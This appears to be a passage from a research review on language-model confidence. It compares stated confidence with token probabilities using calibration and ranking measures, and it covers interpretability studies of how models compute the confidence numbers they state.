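In newer tests, token probability usually ranks answers better than stated confidence does. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the two on multiple-choice questions in four models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for the token probability of the chosen letter and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. When Kumaran used all the signals together to predict correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of their combined explanatory power, and stated confidence typically added about 2%. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer.

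Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, also found token probabilities generally more accurate than stated confidence, but the researchers needed example questions from the same domain to decide how high a probability should count as confident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which stated confidence was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the entropy of a model's token probabilities did much better.

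The calibration advantage that Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence hasn't held everywhere either. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages. The ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two ECEs were about equal. Stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probability in both the African languages and English.

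However, token probabilities have become harder to get. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence for Llama 3 8B on questions about obscure facts, but they couldn't make the same comparison for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because token probabilities weren't available for those models. Toney-Wails and Wails note that some companies that supply them, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, limit them to the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which isn't enough to add up the probabilities of every wording of an answer.

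"Token probability" can also refer to several different numbers for the same answer when a model writes out its reasoning first. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that a confidence score can then use the tokens of the answer, the reasoning or both, and can combine them in different ways.

### One answer in four contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that this problem exists even without reasoning. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Ministral families, on four datasets covering trivia, school science, common misconceptions and exam subjects. Most of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had about 1,000 questions.

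The researchers asked each model a question and told it to reply with the shortest possible guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They recorded the guess and the stated probability, marked the guess right or wrong, and kept all three fixed. They then placed the same guess after several different prompts, had the model compute the probabilities of the guess's tokens each time, and combined these into a single token score. Because the guess stayed the same, any change in its token score had to come from the text before it.

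These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with a reply that starts "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, with a reply that starts "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |

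The stated confidence never changed, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence is clearly the better guide if they computed token probability using the bare question, but that token probability is better if they used the prompt that produced the answer.

The likely explanation is that the same answer can be worded in several ways. When the prompt is only a question, a model that gives the same answer every time may still write it as a full sentence in most runs, so the short form has a low probability. An instruction to reply with only a short guess removes most of the other wordings, and the probability of the short form is then more closely related to whether the model can answer correctly.

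Kim and Kang's tests of individual prompt changes support this. The tests started from the question with "Answer:" and changed it step by step into the prompt that produced the answer. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised the AUROC of the token score by 0.062, and the instruction to give only a short guess added 0.109. The rest of the format added 0.040, but asking for a probability changed the AUROC by only −0.002. These sizes depend on the order of the changes; in a different order, the short-guess instruction added 0.173. Asking for a probability did change the level of the token scores, so it still mattered for calibration.

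The original prompt's advantage could come partly from how the answers were chosen. Each answer was made up of the tokens that were most likely in that context, so their probabilities there tend to be high. To check this, Kim and Kang repeated the test with answers from a prompt that asked for a short guess but no confidence. The token score again ranked answers best in the prompt that had produced them, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 in the prompt that asked for confidence and 0.573 with the bare question.

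### Why the winner changes

Kim and Kang define the gap as the difference between how stated confidence and token probability score on a given measure. With the bare question as the prompt, the gap's average size was 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. Switching to the prompt that produced the answers shifted the gap by an average of 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC, which is about as much as the gap itself.

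On each measure, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, even counting only changes too large to be due to chance. The token score's AUROC rose in all 20, so whenever the better signal changed on that measure, it changed from stated confidence to token probability. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where its direction also varied.

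How strictly answers are marked can also change which signal looks better. By default, Kim and Kang allowed some variation in wording. When they required an exact match, average accuracy fell by 0.106 on the three datasets where this was practical. With the bare question, token scores were usually below the accuracy and stated confidence was always above it. The drop therefore brought token scores up to 0.106 closer to the accuracy and left stated confidence 0.106 further away, so the gap between their errors could move by as much as 0.212. It moved by 0.181, in favour of token probability. With the prompt that produced the answers, both signals were above the accuracy, so both errors grew and the gap changed by only 0.005.

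A study that reports only which measure did better therefore leaves out information readers need. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve earlier comparisons, including those by Tian and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues. These comparisons included 15 methods based on output probabilities, four of which did not fully specify the context. When a model is judging its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer, because that is where someone would use it. Read this way, token probability was the better ranking signal on average in their tests.

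The choice of prompt usually matters less when the answer is a letter. Kim and Kang gave the models two of the datasets in multiple-choice form and told them to reply with only the letter. The ECE shift was small for four of the five models but stayed large for Qwen3.5 9B. In this format, the prompt never changed which signal had the higher AUROC. Kumaran's finding that token probability ranks multiple-choice answers better is therefore less likely to depend on the prompt than a similar finding for free-text answers.

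Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the models' replies and had the models state their confidence in each. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all datasets, the standard form got only 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. When the correct answer to a trivia question was in the less standard form, the wrong answer got slightly more confidence than the correct one. Models that had answered wrongly stated about as much confidence in their own answer as in the correct one.

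These results cover short answers in English from open models that did not reason before answering. Kim and Kang also scored only one exact wording at a time. They did not test Tian and colleagues' method of sampling a model repeatedly and grouping the answers by meaning, which should avoid much of the wording problem.

### When the more likely response is the correct one

A high AUROC across different questions doesn't show that the more likely of two responses to the *same* question is better. Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied both kinds of comparison in *When are likely answers right?*, using open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and six benchmarks in areas such as maths, medicine, coding and following instructions.

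Across the questions in a benchmark, responses with higher sequence probability tended to be correct more often. The relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and negative for base models on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions about format. It also tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate, with a correlation between strength and accuracy of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Some of these relationships look almost perfect in the charts partly because the researchers sorted responses into ten groups and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the noise. Length could also contribute to the relationship, since harder problems may need longer solutions and longer text has a lower sequence probability.

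The pattern mostly disappeared among responses to the same prompt. For each prompt, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses and correlated the responses' sequence probabilities with their correctness. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where the average was positive. They tended to be higher for prompts that the model usually answered correctly.

This matters for *decoding methods*, the procedures that choose a model's output from its token probabilities. Many of them favour likely text. Zenn and Geiping compared eight:

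- Low-temperature sampling sharpens the probabilities at each token.
- Top-k, top-p and ε-sampling exclude unlikely tokens at each step, by three different rules.
- Beam search keeps several partial responses and extends the most promising ones.
- Best-of-N draws N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest sequence probability.
- Scalable power sampling and power-SMC approximate the *power distribution*, which sharpens the probabilities of whole responses.

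The power distribution, $p_\alpha$, raises sequence probabilities to a power $\alpha > 1$ and rescales them to sum to 1, as in Zhang and colleagues' theory of mode collapse. It can differ greatly from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a response starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and A has ten equally likely endings while B has only one. With $\alpha = 4$, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, low-temperature sampling gives B a probability of 0.165. The power distribution gives B a probability of 0.995, because B's one response has a probability of 0.4 and each of A's ten has only 0.06.

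Zenn and Geiping also derive how sharpening affects accuracy. If $f(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \operatorname{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\bigl(f(y),\, \log p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The left side is the change in accuracy on one prompt as sharpening increases. It is positive only if correct responses to *that prompt* tend to be more likely than wrong ones. The measured correlations were negative about as often as they were positive, so there was no reason to expect sharpening to help in general.

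The decoding results agree with this. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more likely responses, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Even with the best settings chosen afterwards, no method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks. The two power methods reliably found more likely responses, which were sometimes more accurate, particularly on MATH500. Beam search often did worse on both likelihood and accuracy, possibly because the software adjusted its scores for length.

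According to the abstract that ICML lists for Zenn and Geiping, power methods often produce responses that are both more likely and more correct than those from low-temperature sampling, while beam search and best-of-N often produce responses that are more likely but less correct. The fuller results support a narrower claim, that power sampling can help on some tasks, most clearly in maths.

Zenn and Geiping also tested majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and its most common answer is chosen. With low-temperature sampling, giving every response one vote generally worked better than weighting the votes by sequence probability. The vote count estimates the probability that the model gives an answer by any line of reasoning, while a sequence probability covers only one. An unusual but valid solution can therefore score lower than a conventional mistake.

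### The argument from training

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to reading token probabilities as estimates about the world at all. Their position paper, which ICML lists for 2026, distinguishes three distributions that people tend to confuse. For a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time, they would be:

- **How people write about it.** The probability of "heads" after "The coin landed on" should match how often writers continue that way.
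- **The best reply to a request for a prediction.** This is heads every time.
- **What the coin does.** The probability of heads is 0.7.

Each stage of training has a different target. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same kind of loss, but the target is now a set of helpful responses instead of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning scores one response at a time, so a model gets the highest average score by always giving the best response, though the penalty for moving away from the base model usually prevents this.

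As in the marble test, giving the best guess conflicts with matching the odds. If a model predicts heads with probability $q$, its chance of being right is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that always predicts heads has a 0.70 chance of being right on each flip, but a model that predicts heads 70% of the time has only a 0.58 chance. Training a model to be right therefore pushes its output probabilities away from the true ones. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers make a "category error" when they describe overconfident token probabilities as a failure of calibration. A model that names the same date of birth in every run may just be giving its best guess each time.

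Using a base model doesn't solve the problem, because people write more about unusual things. Wagner and Abend, for example, cite a finding that language models describe bananas as green. When a base model answers a question, it is also imitating people who were trying to be right.

A stated probability avoids the conflict, since "70%" is the most accurate answer to a question about the coin's odds. Wagner and Abend call this *second-order prediction* and argue that better models and ordinary post-training can improve it. The ICML abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls it "the only theoretically sound method", though the paper's May 2026 text makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. Wagner and Abend concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but cite Tian and colleagues as evidence that these are still better than estimates from token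 probabilities.

### How well the argument holds up

The evidence supports Wagner and Abend on the size of token probabilities. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. The models consistently assigned too high a token probability to the letters they chose. More accurate models were not significantly better calibrated; the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21.

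But the same token probabilities often rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, which got only 29% of the questions right, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. Across the models, AUROC and accuracy were correlated at 0.83. A model that had fully learned to give its best guess would have a token probability of 1 for every answer, so its AUROC would be 0.5. If better training simply pushed models towards that point, AUROC should have fallen as accuracy rose.

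Partial sharpening can explain how the order stays the same. If two questions have two options each, and the preferred options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, cubing all the probabilities and rescaling them so that each pair sums to 1 changes these to 0.77 and 0.999. Both are now too high, but the second is still higher than the first.

When questions have more than two options, sharpening can change how their top answers rank against each other. Suppose one question has two options at 0.5 each, and another has a preferred option at 0.45 and five others at 0.11 each. After the same sharpening, the top probability is still 0.5 for the first question but 0.93 for the second. The second question's top answer was slightly less likely before sharpening, but now looks far safer. So token probabilities can remain informative after post-training, but this is not guaranteed.

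Wagner and Abend's argument is about which number a model should aim to produce, so a good AUROC doesn't refute it, but does show that a number with the wrong target can still be useful. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 questions with known answers to choose a probability below which a model should decline to answer, and declining substantially improved scores when wrong answers were penalized. Stated confidence can be inaccurate even though it has the right target. In Kumaran's tests it ranked answers worse than token probability did, and in the African-language tests it was worse calibrated as well. The comparison by Tian and colleagues is also limited support for a general advantage of stated confidence, since it used models from 2023 and ten samples per question instead of token probabilities.

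Most of the good results for token probability come from multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single token and exactly one option is right. Wagner and Abend's objection is stronger for other kinds of questions. If a model names 7 as a prime below 208, a low token probability may only mean that it could have named many other primes. When a model forecasts an event, the token probability of "yes" may be near 1 because "yes" is the best guess, even if the model would put the chance of the event at 60%.

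## How does a model arrive at the number it states?

When a model writes "90%" after an answer, the figure could come from its token probabilities, so that it states a high number if it was nearly certain of each token in the answer. Lin and colleagues' arithmetic tests already gave some reason to doubt this. The model might instead assess the finished answer separately, as a person might notice a mistake after writing it down. The number could also follow habits of human writing. People favour round numbers and tend to sound sure when they answer questions, and a model that had learned only these habits would write "90%" or "95%" after almost any answer.

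If the stated number is a readout of token probabilities, those probabilities should explain most of the variation in stated confidence. If the model makes a separate assessment, a signal of it should appear inside the model only after the answer is produced. If the number came only from habit, it would hardly depend on the answer. More than one account could be true, since a model could assess its answer and then express the result in the usual round figures.

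### A signal that forms before the question about confidence

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but never on later ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this one-way flow to find out when a model's confidence forms.

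They showed Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, trivia questions with its earlier answers. A line break separated each answer from a request to rate it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request. If the activations there already contain a confidence signal that affects the rating, the signal must have formed before the model was asked for a rating.

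One test used *activation steering*. The researchers averaged the line-break activations for 25 answers with very high ratings and subtracted the average for 25 with very low ones. Adding this difference to the activations in new runs raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, just before the model writes its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

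In another test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averaged inputs, which lowered the ratings to the bottom of the scale. They then restored the original activations at the line break in a single layer, which recovered 24% of the lost confidence even though the answer's tokens were still replaced. Restoring the activations at the next token instead recovered nothing.

The line-break activations seem to carry the model's confidence, not only the content of its answer. When the researchers copied these activations from a run with a low rating into a run with a high one, leaving the second run's question and answer unchanged, the rating fell. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had no such effect.

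Another experiment, with a shorter prompt and a scale from 0 to 9, blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how the model produces its rating. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the rating in up to 21% of runs. Blocking direct attention from the colon to the question or the answer changed it in about 10%, no more than in a control condition. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, and did so in earlier layers. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model stores an assessment just after the answer and retrieves it when asked, which they call *cached retrieval*.

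The model also stores this information outside the line break. With the longer prompt, blocking access to the answer from all later tokens changed 70% of the ratings, and allowing access only from the line break reduced this to 40%. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, overwriting the line-break activations with an average made no difference, probably because the end of the reasoning held the same information. Restoring and swapping activations did work in Magistral Small, as they did in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompt also began by telling the model that it would see one of its own earlier answers, which may have encouraged it to do some evaluation before it was asked to.

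### More than token probabilities, but no more accurate

Kumaran and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in stated confidence they could predict from the answer's token probabilities. They used six summaries, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together these explained 10%. Adding the line-break activations explained a further 38%:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{token}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

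For comparison, the model's own ratings of the same answers in an earlier run explained 40%. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the model computes its probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating either.

This is strong evidence against a simple readout, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence against a link to answer-level probability, because the summaries cover only one wording of each answer and the researchers did not compare the ratings with sampled frequencies.

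They describe the stored signal as a "richer" evaluation of the answer, but the ratings predicted correctness less well than the average token log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The extra 38% includes everything else that influences the rating, whether or not it relates to correctness.

### Correctness or commitment

In a later solo study, Kumaran asked what that extra part is about. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it and say "I don't know". The confidence prompt didn't mention this choice. Each confidence score therefore had two things to predict, whether the answer was right and whether the model would stand by it. Kumaran compared them with

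$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

where the first AUROC is for telling the answers the model kept from those it withheld. Across 46 comparisons in eight models, the average gap for stated confidence was +0.16. For token probability, the average gap was not clearly different from zero. The result didn't depend on the warning in the original prompt that "it's better to be safe than sorry". With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its answers to one set of questions instead of 72%, but the gaps were similar.

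The gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer that it rates below 70%. Its stated confidence then perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, with an AUROC of 1, even if that confidence is purely an estimate of correctness, and a poor one.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The method fits a straight line that predicts one score from the other and keeps only what is left over:

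$$\text{stated confidence} = a + b \times \text{token probability} + \text{remainder}$$

The same procedure in reverse gives the part of token probability that stated confidence can't account for. These are the median AUROCs over eight combinations of model and dataset, all without reasoning:

| Score | Predicting correctness | Predicting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder of stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
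| Remainder of token probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Adding stated confidence to token probability improves predictions of what the model will do, but not of whether its answer is right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects "commit-readiness" more than correctness.

The argument for that conclusion is that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor the later decision. But this holds only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. A model that overestimates its accuracy in geography would state high confidence in its wrong geography answers and later keep them. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, even though both the stated confidence and the decision were based on estimates of correctness. So the result shows that stated confidence and the later decision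 share some influence unrelated to correctness, but not whether that influence is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. The difference hardly matters to a user, because in either case a high number is better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is correct.

### Steering the decision

Kumaran also looked for the decision inside Gemma 4 31B using *linear probes*, which are simple formulas trained to predict something from a model's activations. A probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the decision signal appeared after the answer.

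The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising given that the model makes its decision in the next step, from nearly the same text, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have.

The steering experiment is better evidence, because it changes the decision instead of just predicting it. Kumaran computed one direction in the activations that separates high from low stated confidence, $\mathbf{w}_S$, and another that separates high from low token probability, $\mathbf{w}_T$. The two overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Subtracting the overlap leaves a direction specific to stated confidence:

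$$\mathbf{w}_{S,\text{only}} = \mathbf{w}_S - (\mathbf{w}_S \cdot \hat{\mathbf{w}}_T)\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}_T$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_T$ is $\mathbf{w}_T$ scaled to length 1. With overlaps of this size, 77% to 88% of the squared length of $\mathbf{w}_S$ remains.

Kumaran added this direction, scaled to 12% of the activations' usual size, to the activations at the end of the decision prompt on 200 questions not used to compute it. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model normally withheld only about 15% of its answers, which left little room for a decrease. Steering with the part specific to token probability also shifted the decision. So something specific to stated confidence can affect whether the model keeps its answer, but so can something specific to token probability.

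### Knowing the odds and stating them

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied why models' stated confidence differs from their accuracy. They worked mainly with base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They prompted each model either to solve a problem or to say, without solving it, how confident it was that it could. They trained one linear probe to predict how often the model got each question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence.

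In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. But the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its likely accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a number.

Signals that lie along directions at right angles can still be correlated. Height and weight are separate axes on a chart, but tall people tend to weigh more. Miao and Ungar tested for this by deleting the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. When they instead deleted the directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99%, so the two signals seem largely separate.

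Adding a confidence direction to a model's activations also changed the numbers it stated. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with strong downward steering and 86% with strong upward steering. Directions from base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training had not erased this part of the mechanism.

When one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy were opposed in some layers, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the similarity was as high as +0.26. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem disrupts the rating. However, their combined prompt tells the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, so the written reasoning can't have affected the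 number. The cause must lie in the prompt itself or in how the model prepares for the task.

### Round numbers and a confident tone

A model still has to turn an internal signal into digits, and habit clearly influences this step. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on exam, maths and misconception questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, no model used more than 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often.

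Rounding alone doesn't prove that the numbers are uninformative, since a person with a real estimate might also round it to the nearest five. But the models still preferred round numbers on irregular scales such as 0 to 73, where those numbers have no special meaning. Even so, the ratings were informative, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88.

In some cases, asking for a number seems to lose information about confidence that the model can express in words. In Kumaran's tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, Gemma 4 31B rated nearly 99% of its answers at exactly 100, and the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. When it chose from labels such as "Highly likely", the AUROC was 0.64.

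In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. In two 3-billion-parameter models, they took wrong answers with high stated confidence, substituted the right answer, and kept the cases where confidence then dropped. They traced the difference in confidence to a small set of connections, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Many of the same components mattered on all three sets of questions tested, which suggests a general tendency towards high numbers.

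Suppressing such a push doesn't necessarily make the numbers more informative. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the activations of ten components in Llama 3.2 3B with averages, the ECE on one dataset fell from 0.570 to 0.018, but the Brier score was still 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% for every answer would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16.

The evidence from training data is weaker. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) estimates whether a model's stated confidence is influenced more by training texts about the question's topic or by texts that merely contain similar talk of confidence. For OLMo2 13B, the texts about confidence had the greater estimated influence in about 56% of comparisons, but for two 7B models, the texts about the topic usually did. The results barely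 changed when the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation, so the method may reveal more about the wording of the prompt than about why the model stated a particular number.

### Do these results agree?

The three main studies agree that stated confidence doesn't faithfully report the best available evidence about correctness. They seem to disagree about how good it is. Kumaran and colleagues call it "sophisticated self-evaluation", while Miao and Ungar call it largely detached from accuracy. Part of the difference comes from what the models were asked to rate. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma rate an existing answer, while Miao and Ungar had models rate their chances before attempting the problem, so the two studies may not be measuring the same confidence signal.

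*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* interprets these findings as a *readout failure*, in which the model has the information but doesn't put it into the number. Its results for Gemma 3 4B fit that description well. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, with an AUROC of 0.554, while the best probe of its activations reached 0.837. In Gemma 4 31B, though, Kumaran's correctness probe and token probability both reached 0.66 on the same questions, so that model may have had little information beyond token probability that its stated confidence could have left out.

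Most of the evidence fits an account in which a model produces an answer and then assesses it. In this account, the assessment is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct, and writing habits then limit the stated number to a few high values. How much each step contributes probably varies between models.

### From small open models to large ones

Experiments like these require access to a model's activations, and these studies used models with between 3 and 31 billion parameters. The evidence for larger models comes from their behaviour. Kumaran tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, and found that stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests, with a median gap of +0.16. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also tend to state round numbers.

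The internal details are less likely to be the same in other models. In Gemma 4 31B, the directions for stated confidence and token probability had a cosine similarity of at most 0.48 in the layers that mattered most. In Gemma 3 27B, a model of similar size from the same developer, it was about 0.80, too high for Kumaran to separate the two reliably, so the steering experiment covers only one model. Miao and Ungar also leave open whether their result holds in larger models. Gemma 3 4B's ratings were nearly uninformative, but GPT-5.2's had an AUROC of 0.88 in Dai and Wang's tests.

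All of these experiments are about the confidence a model states in a single answer. When a model lists five jokes with probabilities, it also writes each number just after a response, so a stored assessment of that response could influence the number. But here the model must state how likely the response is, not whether it is correct, and its context includes the numbers it gave to earlier jokes.

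## When can stated numbers be trusted as a ranking?

A model's stated probabilities can be far too high and still rank its answers correctly. Suppose the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, and those it gives with 85% confidence are right 50% of the time. Neither stated number is usable as a probability, but someone with time to check only a few answers should still start with the ones at 85%.

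Order survives any strictly increasing change, which is one that always turns a larger number into a larger number. If $p$ is the true chance that an answer is correct and the model states $g(p)$, then for any two answers

$$g(p_1) > g(p_2) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad p_1 > p_2$$

as long as $g$ is strictly increasing and is the same function for both answers. Sharpening a base model's probabilities is a change of this kind for exact strings of equal quality. But real stated numbers may not come from any such function. If a model overstates its confidence by 20 points in history and by 5 in maths, the order within each subject survives and the order across them may not.

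Suppose a model answers five questions with stated confidences of 95%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and only the first, third and fourth answers are correct. The average confidence is 84% and the accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 24 points. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. The correct answer has the higher number in the three pairs with the 60% answer, the lower number in two pairs, and the same number in one, so

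$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{3 + 0.5}{6} \approx 0.58$$

Subtracting 24 points from every number would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC at 0.58. Any other strictly increasing change would also leave the AUROC the same. Rounding can change it, because rounding can create ties. If the model had written 90% instead of 95%, its first three answers would tie and the AUROC would be 0.67.

So these numbers are poor as probabilities and not much better as a ranking. A model's numbers have to be tested on a fair number of questions with known answers to see whether they put its answers in the right order. Even with 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05.

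### Candidates, questions and models

People use stated numbers to rank the candidates in one list, the answers to different questions, and the answers from different prompts or models. Good results for one of these uses don't carry over to the others.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of stated numbers that are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers to the same question. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and it states 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. If half the questions are easy, the numbers' AUROC across questions is 0.95. But when the model answers the same question several times, all its answers get the same number.

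To measure the ability to choose, Taubenfeld and colleagues took every pair of responses to the same question in which one was correct and the other wrong. Their score, *within-question discrimination*, is the share of pairs in which the correct response had the higher confidence. They sampled 30 responses to each question from nine open models, on four sets of maths, knowledge and reasoning problems. They also held weighted votes, in which each response counted for more if its confidence was higher, and worked out how many unweighted votes would do as well as ten weighted ones:

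| Confidence score | ECE after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Unweighted votes needed to match ten weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Geometric mean of the response's token probabilities | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| Token probability of "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated score was the worst at choosing between answers to the same question. The formula that Taubenfeld and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, which may put stated numbers at a disadvantage because models often repeat the same few values. The numbers from 0 to 100 were still of some use, and they worked better as voting weights after the researchers rescaled them. With the raw numbers, ten weighted votes did only as well as 12.5 unweighted ones.

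Lists of candidates create another problem when people compare them across questions. The stated probabilities in a list often don't sum to 1, so some users *normalise* them, which means dividing each number by the list's total. Here are two invented lists:

| | Stated probabilities | Total | Top candidate as stated | Top candidate after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
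| Question B | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Normalising can't change the order within a list, because it divides every number by the same total, but it does reverse the order of the two questions' top candidates. The stated numbers are the right ones to compare if the missing 0.40 in question A represents answers that the model didn't list. If the total had no effect on the numbers the model stated, the normalised ones are probably better.

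Totals can also be too high: Jhang cites work in which the confidences of listed candidates often summed to more than 1. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), models made up wrong alternatives to their own answers, and these also got high confidence on average. If a model gives its answer 0.9 and each of two invented alternatives 0.8, it only slightly prefers its answer, and normalising reduces the 0.9 to 0.36. If it gives another answer 0.6 and the two alternatives 0.1 each, the 0.6 becomes 0.75. Normalising therefore reverses the ranking of the two answers, which looks like an improvement here because the model preferred the second answer to its alternatives much more strongly. Since normalising can help or hurt, researchers should decide whether to do it before they see which choice gives the better result.

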